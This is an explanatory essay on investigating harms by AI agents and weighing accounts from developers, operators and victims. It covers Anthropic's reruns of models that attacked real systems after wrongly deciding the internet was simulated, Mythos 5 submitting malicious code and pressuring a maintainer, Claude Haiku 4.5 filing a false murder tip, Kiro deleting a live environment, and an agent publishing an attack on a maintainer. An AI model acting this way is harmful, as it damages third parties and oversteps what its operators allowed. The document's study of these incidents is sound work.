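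This model responded more to whether access was permitted than to whether the company was real. It acted against the company's site in about 69% of unchanged reruns, and adding a record that showed an established business barely changed that rate, to about 67%. Adding a banner to the site that said access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firm note in the user's turn cut it to zero.

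The reason Opus 4.7 gave correctly predicted which change would stop it from attacking. This is good evidence that the reason was at least part of the cause, but it does not make the attack reasonable. The model raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and when the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had. Because agents admit fault so readily, that concession is weak evidence of what Opus 4.7 believed during the attack, and the effect of the banner is better evidence.

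In the July account, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it was the only model that recognised that its target was real and kept going. By September, Anthropic was more worried about Mythos 5.

The internal research model started more carefully. The test environment had automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. It used around 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was a complete replica. Separate instances classified 66% of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, but the model had classified only 31% that way during the original run. This comparison is fairer than the one for Mythos 5 because the original model was actively considering whether the internet was real. The model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of reruns.

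Unlike Mythos 5, it accepted criticism. When the researchers suggested that its reading of the evidence had been biased, it agreed at least partly in every answer, and in 28% of answers it also changed its conclusion about the internet.

Resampling also undermined July's most reassuring finding, that this model stopped by itself. When the researchers reran the model from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When they replaced the company with a fictional one, it never did, so recognising a real company contributed to the model's backing off but was rarely enough to make it do so.

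A low chance of stopping within ten actions could still add up over a long run. If every further ten actions independently carried the same 5.5% chance, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). But if its decisions are closely linked, a model that fails to stop at first might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

In the test with the clearest practical lesson, the researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they reran the task from the point where the original target went down, the model gave up within four turns every time. The lack of such an option in the original run helps explain why the model needed to justify the attack, and its belief that it was on a replica of the internet may explain how it did so.

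### Whether the tests can be trusted

Resampling places a model in a situation that never quite existed, and even a harmless edit may affect what the model does. When the researchers inserted a neutral sentence into the internal model's reasoning, it backed off 14% of the time, compared with 5.5% when they inserted nothing. That difference may be partly chance, but it is a good reason to compare each edit with a neutral edit as well as with the untouched transcript. Even compared with the neutral sentence, the statement that the environment was real had a large effect, raising the rate to 100%.

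Artificiality is a bigger problem for the overall rates than for the differences between conditions. It could easily make Opus 4.7 more or less aggressive in general, but it less easily explains why the model would ignore a business record and obey a banner, since both were edits to the same transcript.

The same reasoning applies to errors by the AI models that graded the answers, since Anthropic's staff could not check all of the grading. If the grader missed a fifth of Mythos 5's admissions of possible harm, the true figures would be about 16% and 34% instead of 13% and 27%, and asking privately would still have roughly doubled the rate of admissions. The comparison fails only if the grader's error rate differs between the two conditions, for example if Mythos 5 phrases its admissions more bluntly in private and the grader detects more of them as a result.

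Another objection is that the reruns began with a transcript in which the model was already well beyond its limits, so it may simply have carried on. The experiment with reminders suggests that this does happen. This matters a great deal for predicting what the model would do elsewhere, but less for explaining why one particular run went wrong, because the earlier actions were part of that run too.

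Anthropic therefore built new simulated exercises, which the models started from scratch. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. This shows that models can take such actions without existing misbehaviour in the transcript. But an automated auditor was trying to provoke harm, and in every harmful run the model had said, this time correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

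Better support comes from a second team working on a separate incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the institute deliberately gave agents access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026).

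In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe their own experiments in simulated copies of that test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. These experiments have the limits of any simulation, but they make it less likely that Anthropic's particular edits or graders caused the mismatch between what Mythos 5 said and what it did.

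### Why Anthropic still puts the model's words first

Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and internal tools produce results that depend on details of their setup and leave more room for interpretation.

The company had just retracted a claim because, in July, it had mistakenly taken a model's words as a report of what the model believed. In September the researchers mostly treated the model's answers as behaviour to be measured, and looked at how they changed with the wording, the timing and the supposed audience. Someone who had interviewed Mythos 5 once, late in its run, would probably have heard a confident statement that everything was simulated. The researchers found the evidence of bias by asking the same thing many times under different conditions.

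Familiarity is still a limited reason for trust, because experience helps a researcher understand what a model wrote but can't supply a cause the model left out. A well-designed rerun is better evidence of whether a particular fact influenced an action than the model's answer is. Opus 4.7's response to the banner is a good example.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes differed over what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning. An inquiry can avoid part of that dispute by first asking what would have stopped the agent, which reruns can help answer, and then asking what the agent believed.

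Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of that run. It has also engaged METR to investigate all four incidents independently, but METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. METR's other recent work on Anthropic addresses different questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the company's August report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic, which built the three models, has so far provided the only detailed account of how they responded to the tests.

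## What developers and operators say after a harm

Anthropic is the main source of information about its own incidents, which is not unusual. The people who set up an agent usually know the most about it, and they often have the most to lose if the set-up was at fault. Investigators still need their statements, because some facts, such as why a clinic switched off a confirmation step, may not appear in any log.

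### Who is speaking

At least four parties may know something useful about a harm, though news reports tend to quote "the company" as a single witness. At the clinic, a receptionist might supervise the agent while the manager gives it instructions.

| Speaker | What they may be the only one to know | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | How it trained the model; whether other customers reported the same mistake | Sales, lawsuits, tighter regulation |
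| The clinic | What permissions it gave the agent; why it dropped the confirmation step; earlier complaints | Patients, refunds, insurance cover |
| The receptionist | What appeared on the screen; whether there was time to check it | A job |
| The manager | Which Marsh the message meant; what the agent was supposed to check | Authority, perhaps a job |

The developer's and operator's interests conflict, which helps an investigator. The developer has a reason to point out that the clinic switched off the confirmation step, and the clinic has a reason to ask how many other customers had the same trouble. This check on each side's account is weaker when one company is both developer and operator, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face attack, because no business partner with inside knowledge has a reason to contradict the company. A press statement can also hide the conflict by merging what the receptionist,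 the manager and the software supplier each reported, so investigators should ask who supplied each fact.

### How a statement can mislead without being false

The clinic told a newspaper that a software fault had affected a small number of bookings. If nobody had read the transcript by then, the clinic was presenting a guess about the cause as a finding. Anthropic's withdrawn claim about what Claude "believed" had the same problem. Companies are under pressure to comment early, and an early statement does less damage if it separates what they have confirmed from what they suspect.

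A statement can also be accurate but answer a narrower question than the one people are asking. The clinic might announce that no patient data left its systems, which would be true but wouldn't help a patient who missed an appointment. Or it might leave out that it had switched off the confirmation step, as OpenAI's first statement left out the earlier warnings. Readers can't detect such an omission from the statement alone.

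Judgements about responsibility are harder to spot when they are worded as technical diagnoses. "User error" presents one of several conditions, the manager's ambiguous message, as the cause. "Misconfiguration" identifies a setting but leaves out who chose it and why the product allowed it. Either label might be fair, but an investigator should set it aside and ask who changed which setting, and what the agent then did.

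### What Cruise knew and what it told people

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). It hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Few cases show so clearly what a company's staff knew each time they made a statement, although a robotaxi differs from an agent built on a language model.

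The detail comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired the day after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents for its report, which Cruise (2024) published. In an attached analysis, the engineering firm Exponent explains that the car moved again because its software wrongly identified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. If the software had identified a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop.

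At 12:16 a.m. Cruise's communications staff drafted a line for reporters stating that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". According to Quinn Emanuel, they did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer reported the dragging in a 77-person internal channel. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the public statement because, one interviewee said, Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, along with a 21-second video that ended before the dragging. They dropped the line only on 13 October, after a lawyer objected.

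By Exponent's timings, the claim that the car came to a "complete stop" was almost literally true. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about 0.05 seconds later. But anyone reading the claim would assume that the car had stayed where it was.

Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and then wait for questions. The officials came from agencies including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Notes from a preparatory meeting describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". Yet nobody from Cruise raised it unprompted in that day's briefings, so what officials learned depended largely on how smoothly the video played.

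| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | The shorter video and the "complete stop" line | A city politician told *Forbes*, which reported it on 6 October |
| NHTSA | The full video over a failing connection, then a copy | NHTSA staff watched the copy |
| DMV | Probably the full video, over a failing connection | Another government agency told the DMV |
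| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, up to six times, with no connection trouble | The officials saw the car move and asked about it |
| CPUC | A phone call that did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, after a formal request |

The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remember the full video playing, but one remembers it ending where the DMV says it did, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but the firm heard only Cruise's witnesses and interviewed no regulators. It also considered the dispute irrelevant, because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging outright.

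Two of Cruise's participants recalled someone mentioning that the car had entered a "minimal risk condition", a regulatory term for the low-risk state a driverless car adopts when something goes wrong. The term was correct, but nobody could have learned from it that a woman was under the car.

Cruise's written reports had the same gap, although NHTSA's rules require a description of events before, during and after a crash. The first report, filed on 3 October, omitted the dragging. The paralegal who wrote it told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about it. Before filing the second report, he asked colleagues whether there were any updates and how the pedestrian was. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that there was no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA that there were no updates. A company can therefore mislead a regulator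 through someone who does not intend to, even when dozens of colleagues know the truth.

Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for the omissions and reported that four earlier crash reports needed more detail.

The question of intent took longer. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's employees had intended to mislead regulators. One of its better arguments was that Cruise was unlikely to have sent the full video to one agency while trying to hide it from another. But that November the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that the company had agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

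In its summary of the law firm's findings, Cruise had applied the conclusion about intent only to the "oral briefings on October 3". The criminal charge concerned a written report, so the summary and the admission do not strictly conflict. But a reader who concluded in January that investigators had cleared Cruise of deception would have been badly misinformed.

### Whether Kiro or its user caused the AWS outage

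Kiro is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers use to examine their costs. Four people familiar with the matter said that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Employees told the paper that AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

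Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. It had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

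The two accounts have a lot in common and disagree mainly about which condition to call the cause. In its post, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, and the newspaper's article had covered the permissions.

Amazon makes a strong case about prevention, because an agent without permission to delete a system can't delete it. The company now requires a second person to review access to live systems. But its claim that any tool could have caused the outage is only about what the permissions allowed. It doesn't show that an engineer with those permissions would have tried to fix the problem by deleting the environment. Gizmodo pointed out that a person could have made the same error, but that an AI agent made this one.

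Running Kiro repeatedly from the same point could show how often it makes the same choice, and experienced engineers could say what they would have done. Amazon does not appear to have published such a test, the transcript or its internal review. Whether "user error" is a fair description depends heavily on whether Kiro asked for permission to delete the environment and whether the engineer agreed, which the transcript should show.

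The Financial Times reported two outages at AWS and quoted Amazon saying that "in both instances" the cause was user error. Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon. If so, Amazon's statement was accurate and the newspaper had named the wrong division, but many readers must have taken the denial to mean that there had been no second event.

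A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have been a correction to the draft rather than a cover-up, so an inquiry would need to know who removed the phrase and what they knew.

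Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that only one involved AI tools, and that in that one "the cause was unrelated to AI". But in the same post it explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The two statements are compatible only if "the cause" means the weakness in Amazon's systems that let the engineer's mistake spread, because in any ordinary sense the bad advice was one of the causes.

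The press accounts have weaknesses too. Anonymous sources may not have been close to the work, and some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times were sceptical of AI tools that Amazon was pressing its developers to use. Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its March claims. But Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation in which Kiro was not at fault.

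### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why the label "user error" invites suspicion. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's behaviour despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In EPIC's summary, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects "the integrity of the technological system", and this can happen by accident or by design. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Air France pilots, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

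In the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish connects moral crumple zones to the promise of a "human in the loop", which reassures people that human judgement can always override the machine. If it can't in practice, the human can be held responsible for decisions they had no real chance to stop.

To apply the idea, an investigator has to establish that blame fell on the nearest person and that this person lacked control. In the Kiro case, blame fell on an engineer, but how much control the engineer had is unknown. If the engineer saw the proposed deletion and approved it, they had plenty. If Kiro acted without asking, under permissions the engineer didn't know about, the greater fault lies with whoever set up the role and let AI tools inherit it. Amazon used both "user error" and "misconfigured role", and the latter fits this second version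 better. In the March case, the engineer was free to ignore the AI tool's advice but may have had no way of knowing that the wiki was out of date.

The idea fits Cruise less well. The taxi had no driver, so the obvious person to blame was the driver of the other car, who had full control of it and whom the police judged most at fault. Cruise was right to correct early news reports that had left that driver out, but it should also have described the rest of the accident, including 20 feet of movement by the taxi that the other driver had nothing to do with.

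The paralegal is a better candidate, since he had signed off the second report alone and without the facts. To its credit, Quinn Emanuel did not leave the blame with him and criticised the senior lawyers who had delegated the job and barely supervised it. However, many of Cruise's senior leaders had left by the time Quinn Emanuel's report came out, so criticising them did the company less harm than it would have in October.

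GM largely escaped scrutiny. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that the law firm's clients included GM, and that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. In one of its few appearances in the report, GM looks good because it urged Cruise to disclose the dragging in the third report to NHTSA. Elish's idea draws attention to blame falling on people with too little power, but an investigator should also look for powerful parties that an account leaves out.

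### When a statement deserves more weight

People seldom volunteer damaging facts about themselves unless they believe them, so courts sometimes admit second-hand reports of such admissions as evidence. But it can be hard to tell whose interest a statement harms. Amazon's admission that it had misconfigured an engineer's permissions looks like a statement against interest, because it concedes a lapse in AWS's controls. However, it also shifts blame away from Kiro, a product AWS sells. The admission is therefore good evidence that the permissions were wrong, but not that Kiro's decision was sound.

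Cruise's admission of intent is more persuasive because it harmed the company, but it was also part of a bargain with prosecutors. Claims Journal (2024) reported a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off as long as the company keeps to the terms. To avoid a trial, a company might concede more than it believes, so an investigator should look for support elsewhere. There is overwhelming support for the omission but less for intent, although two people told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

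The note about the "biggest issue" is better evidence of what Cruise's staff knew than anything they said in interviews months later, because it dates from before any regulator had complained, when they had no accusation to answer. The phone call to the CPUC is harder to judge. A Cruise employee says he offered to show the full video, while the CPUC's analyst swore that he did not. Quinn Emanuel found internal messages supporting the employee, written before the CPUC accused Cruise of anything, so he is unlikely to have invented the offer later as a defence. But the messages came from him and from a colleague who may have heard about the call from him, so they don't independently confirm his account.

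A specific claim is more useful than a vague one because other people can check it. When Amazon said that the outage affected one service in one region, customers elsewhere could contradict it. They could not test Amazon's word "brief", and its post gave no figure to compare with the reported 13 hours. Cruise's "complete stop" line was also specific, but when a *Forbes* reporter asked to see the video to check it, Cruise decided to tell the media that it was no longer sharing video. Refusing a check removes the main reason to believe a statement, though it does not prove the statement false.

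Underlying records help most, provided that the developer or operator hasn't been too selective in sharing them. When the DMV asked for footage with all nine camera views, Cruise first showed officials a nine-minute video with six. It was far longer than the original 45-second video but lacked the low front angles that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. The DMV insisted on the 45-second video, and Cruise uploaded it that day. City officials had watched that shorter video ten days earlier and noticed the car move without anyone pointing it out.

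## What the people affected know

When the clinic's agent cancelled Leah's appointments, each cancellation took about a second, and the log records the time. One patient had to wait three weeks for the next free slot and missed an assessment that her employer wanted before she returned to work. The clinic's computers had no record of this, but she could have explained it in one phone call.

People affected by an agent can often establish that a harm happened, how bad it was, how long it lasted and what it meant in their circumstances, but they can rarely see the cause. This patient didn't know what the manager had typed or what the search had returned. The text came from the clinic's usual number, so she had no reason to think an agent was involved and didn't know who ran it. Hugging Face was a very unusual victim because it could reconstruct thousands of its attackers' actions from logs.

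### The false tip to Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, a false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, arrived through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect information about open murder cases. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model had been "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages".

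Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police had the tip in their records but knew nothing about it until then. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then looked for it, found it marked as spam and confirmed that it had gone no further. An officer reading the form could not have known that an AI model had written it. Anthropic could not have learned from Claude's transcript what the police did with the tip.

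Anthropic reported on 9 October that the incident and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the police said that the city took the incident "very seriously" and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

These statements don't conflict on any fact. Anthropic was describing what the tip led to, and the best evidence for its description is the police finding that the tip never reached homicide detectives. But officials have not explained why the tip went to spam, so outsiders can't tell whether a safeguard worked or the city was lucky. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

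The police were also concerned about things that "impact" doesn't cover, such as how long they had gone without knowing. They called it a two-month delay, but Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and told them nine days later. They also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". In a log of submitted forms, a false murder tip might look much like a false entry in a restaurant survey.

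The police account has limits too. A department that runs a public tip line has a reason to direct attention to the company that misused the line. The department also can't fully speak for the victim's relatives. Because the police have not disclosed which murder the tip concerned, the public can't tell whether the family knows about the tip.

Only Anthropic could explain why Claude was able to submit the tip, because the police couldn't have learned from the tip what instructions the model had been given. According to the company's report, which ABC News quotes, those instructions barred Claude from buying things, logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data or making destructive submissions, but didn't forbid it to submit forms in general.

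Anthropic's report left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police spoke publicly, and readers can compare Anthropic's account with theirs in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). When an affected organisation has not spoken publicly, readers have only Anthropic's assessment of the harm.

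### How Scott Shambaugh investigated his attacker

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make some of the code faster. Willison noted at the time that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which marks work suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh rejected the change because the account belonged to an AI agent. The agent then looked up his past work and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words.

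Shambaugh knew straight away that he had been harmed and that an agent had done it, but he did not know who ran the agent or what instructions it had. His main source on its actions was the agent itself. Its second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed what it had done under headings such as "Counterattack" and included the commands it had used to "research the target". Other people could check much of this because the proposal and the comments on it were public.

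The agent's account of Shambaugh's motives was much less reliable. It attributed his decision to "ego and insecurity". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken, to give a beginner something useful to learn on. The agent's logs could show that he had closed the proposal, but he was the best source on his reasons.

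Shambaugh could also describe the damage. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but the agent's operator could not have learned as much from a log. He then found that the news site Ars Technica had covered the story using quotations he had never written. He could tell at once that they were false, while most readers would have had no reason to doubt them. The site admitted that AI had produced them.

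Shambaugh asked the public for help finding out whether a person had been directing the agent. Robert Lehmann, a reader, showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. The data showed 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack published eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that the agent had acted autonomously.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were apparently five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that a "not" is missing, but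 an investigator would have to ask the operator to confirm that.

The operator also shared the agent's "soul" file, a plain-English description of its personality. It included "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", along with an instruction not to be an asshole. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added.

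With this material, Shambaugh estimated the odds of three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | Long, continuous activity; research and posts produced too fast for a person; the operator's denial | The operator could have sent it a message at any time |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, waited six days and gave a half-hearted apology | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a wish to provoke people |
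| A person was posing as an agent | 5% | An estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents | The speed and hours of the activity |

These are one person's judgements, but he set out his reasons, so others can disagree with particular steps. The GitHub data is the strongest evidence because it didn't come from the operator. It counts heavily against the third explanation but barely helps to choose between the first two, since an agent can work for 59 hours whether or not somebody sends it one nasty instruction. Shambaugh had to rely largely on the operator's statement and the agent's posts to choose between those two. These sources may not be independent, because the operator could also publish on the agent's blog.

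The agent's later comments were little help. In one, it said both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh advised against giving that comment much weight. The agent had also posted an apology, which begins "I crossed a line" in Longterm Wiki's copy, but the attack stayed online.

Shambaugh argues that the agent's degree of autonomy makes little difference to the public, because either way personal attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace. That is fair as a warning, but the degree of autonomy matters a great deal for responsibility. An operator who ordered the attack is responsible for it in a way that one who carelessly left an agent running is not. To determine how autonomous the agent was, an investigator would need the operator's messages and the history of the soul file. No developer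 could have supplied the whole story, because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

### What patients report and medical records miss

Medicine has better measurements of how victims' accounts compare with records. Joel Weissman and colleagues (2008) interviewed 998 people who had recently been in hospital in Massachusetts and separately reviewed their medical records. Doctors used similar methods to decide whether each source described an adverse event, meaning an injury caused by care rather than illness.

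Interviews revealed at least one adverse event for 23% of patients, and records for 11%. The two methods often picked out different people. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two methods agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For adverse events of any kind, kappa was 0.20, which means the two methods agreed on about 77% of patients. They would have agreed on about 71% even if they had been unrelated, mostly because neither would have found anything. These figures imply that roughly 5% of patients had an event according to both methods, 18% according to the interview alone and 6% according to the records alone, so an investigator who used only one method would have missed many events.

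The records showed 11 events that were both serious and preventable. The interviews added 21 more. In nine of those, the symptoms began after the patient had gone home, so the hospital's record could hardly have included them. The other 12 happened in the hospital, but the staff had not recorded them.

Later research suggests that the value of asking the people affected depends on how thoroughly an institution already checks for harm. Alisa Khan and colleagues (2017) surveyed 717 parents and carers of children in four American hospitals, collected reports from staff and reviewed records. Families reported 255 incidents. Doctors classed about half as safety concerns, and 22 as preventable adverse events. Adding the families' reports to the other sources raised the detected rate of adverse events by only about 10%. But families reported adverse events at nearly three times the rate recorded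 in the hospitals' ordinary incident-reporting systems.

For AI agents, the comparison with ordinary reporting is probably more relevant, because few operators search their agents' work as thoroughly as Khan's team searched those wards. The figures don't apply directly to agents, since a patient is usually present when care goes wrong, while a person harmed by an agent may never learn that the agent exists.

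### The Post Office and its computers

In the British Post Office scandal, courts accepted a computer system's records even though the people affected disputed them. From about 1999, sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local post offices, had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence.

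Jo Hamilton ran a Post Office branch in a Hampshire village. She rang the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000, followed the instructions and watched the figure double. She knew that she had not taken the money, but she couldn't see inside Horizon to find out what had gone wrong. The Post Office's investigator reported finding no evidence of theft. The Post Office still charged her with theft, and dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting.

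The helpline told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems. One unexplained shortfall is weak evidence that a national computer system is faulty. For years, only the Post Office and Fujitsu could count the hundreds of similar complaints from people who had never met, which together were much stronger evidence.

Ruling in 2019 on a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 but upheld three others because Horizon's figures had not been essential to those cases. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Ministers accepted that this might clear some guilty people, so a quashed conviction doesn't prove that a particular sub-postmaster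 was telling the truth.

A witness can know a record is wrong without knowing why. Hamilton's inability to explain the shortfall counted against her, but it was what one would expect from an honest person using faulty software she couldn't inspect.

A change in the law made it harder for defendants in England and Wales to challenge computer records. Until April 2000, prosecutors who relied on such a record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the machine was reliable. But the evidence is usually in error logs that the other side holds.

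The Law Commission reasoned partly that most computer errors are immediately obvious or come from someone entering the wrong data. Horizon's bugs often caused errors that were not immediately obvious and did not come from data entry. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly in criminal cases. The presumption was still law when the consultation closed in April 2025, and anyone in a dispute now would need to check whether it has changed.

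The Commission's reasoning would also have missed the clinic's mistake. The mistake wasn't obvious, because every call returned "success", and what the manager typed was ambiguous but true. Unlike in the Horizon case, a court that presumed the booking system was working would be right, since the system cancelled exactly the appointments the agent told it to cancel. The danger is that somebody takes an accurate record of the cancellations as proof that the clinic intended them.

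### Testimonial injustice

People like Hamilton can suffer what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is, so an innocent misjudgement doesn't count. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves despite the evidence. Testimonial injustice harms the speaker as someone capable of knowing things, and it deprives everybody else of what the speaker knows.

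This describes part of the Horizon scandal. Too many people at the Post Office seem to have assumed that a sub-postmaster with a shortfall was dishonest or incompetent. But a juror could also have convicted one without any such prejudice, simply by trusting the computer too much. Fricker doesn't generally treat excessive credibility as a testimonial injustice. José Medina objected in 2011 that credibility is comparative, so too much for one source can mean too little for those who contradict it. Medina's version is more useful for harms by AI agents, where an affected person will often be contradicting a log. (A log isn't a speaker, but people can still give it more credit than it deserves.)

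The way an organisation sets up an investigation can have the same effect. Kok and colleagues (2022) applied Fricker's ideas to investigations of serious incidents in Dutch hospitals, using 73 interviews, mostly with staff, managers, investigators and inspectors. They concluded that the structure of an investigation can help or hinder people in contributing what they know, and that merely urging investigators to listen better does not address this. An incident form for AI agents could easily create such a barrier by requiring the name of the model, which would prevent Leah's patients from filing a report.

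Skill and free time also affect whose account is heard. Shambaugh already understood how such agents worked and spent hours writing a response on the day of the attack. He wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready."

An investigator still need not believe everything an affected person says. Fricker asks hearers to correct for prejudice, not to suspend judgement. If a patient says that she lost three weeks' wages and that the booking software has a bug, she is well placed to know about her wages but not about the software. If she is wrong about the bug, it would be unfair to doubt her about the wages for that reason.

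### How affected people can be wrong

Memory is the most obvious problem. Weissman's team interviewed patients 6 to 12 months after they left hospital, and by then some had probably forgotten events and misremembered others. The wording of a question can also alter a memory. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, they asked the students whether they had seen any broken glass. There had been none, but 32% of the "smashed into" group said yes, compared with 14% of the "hit" group.

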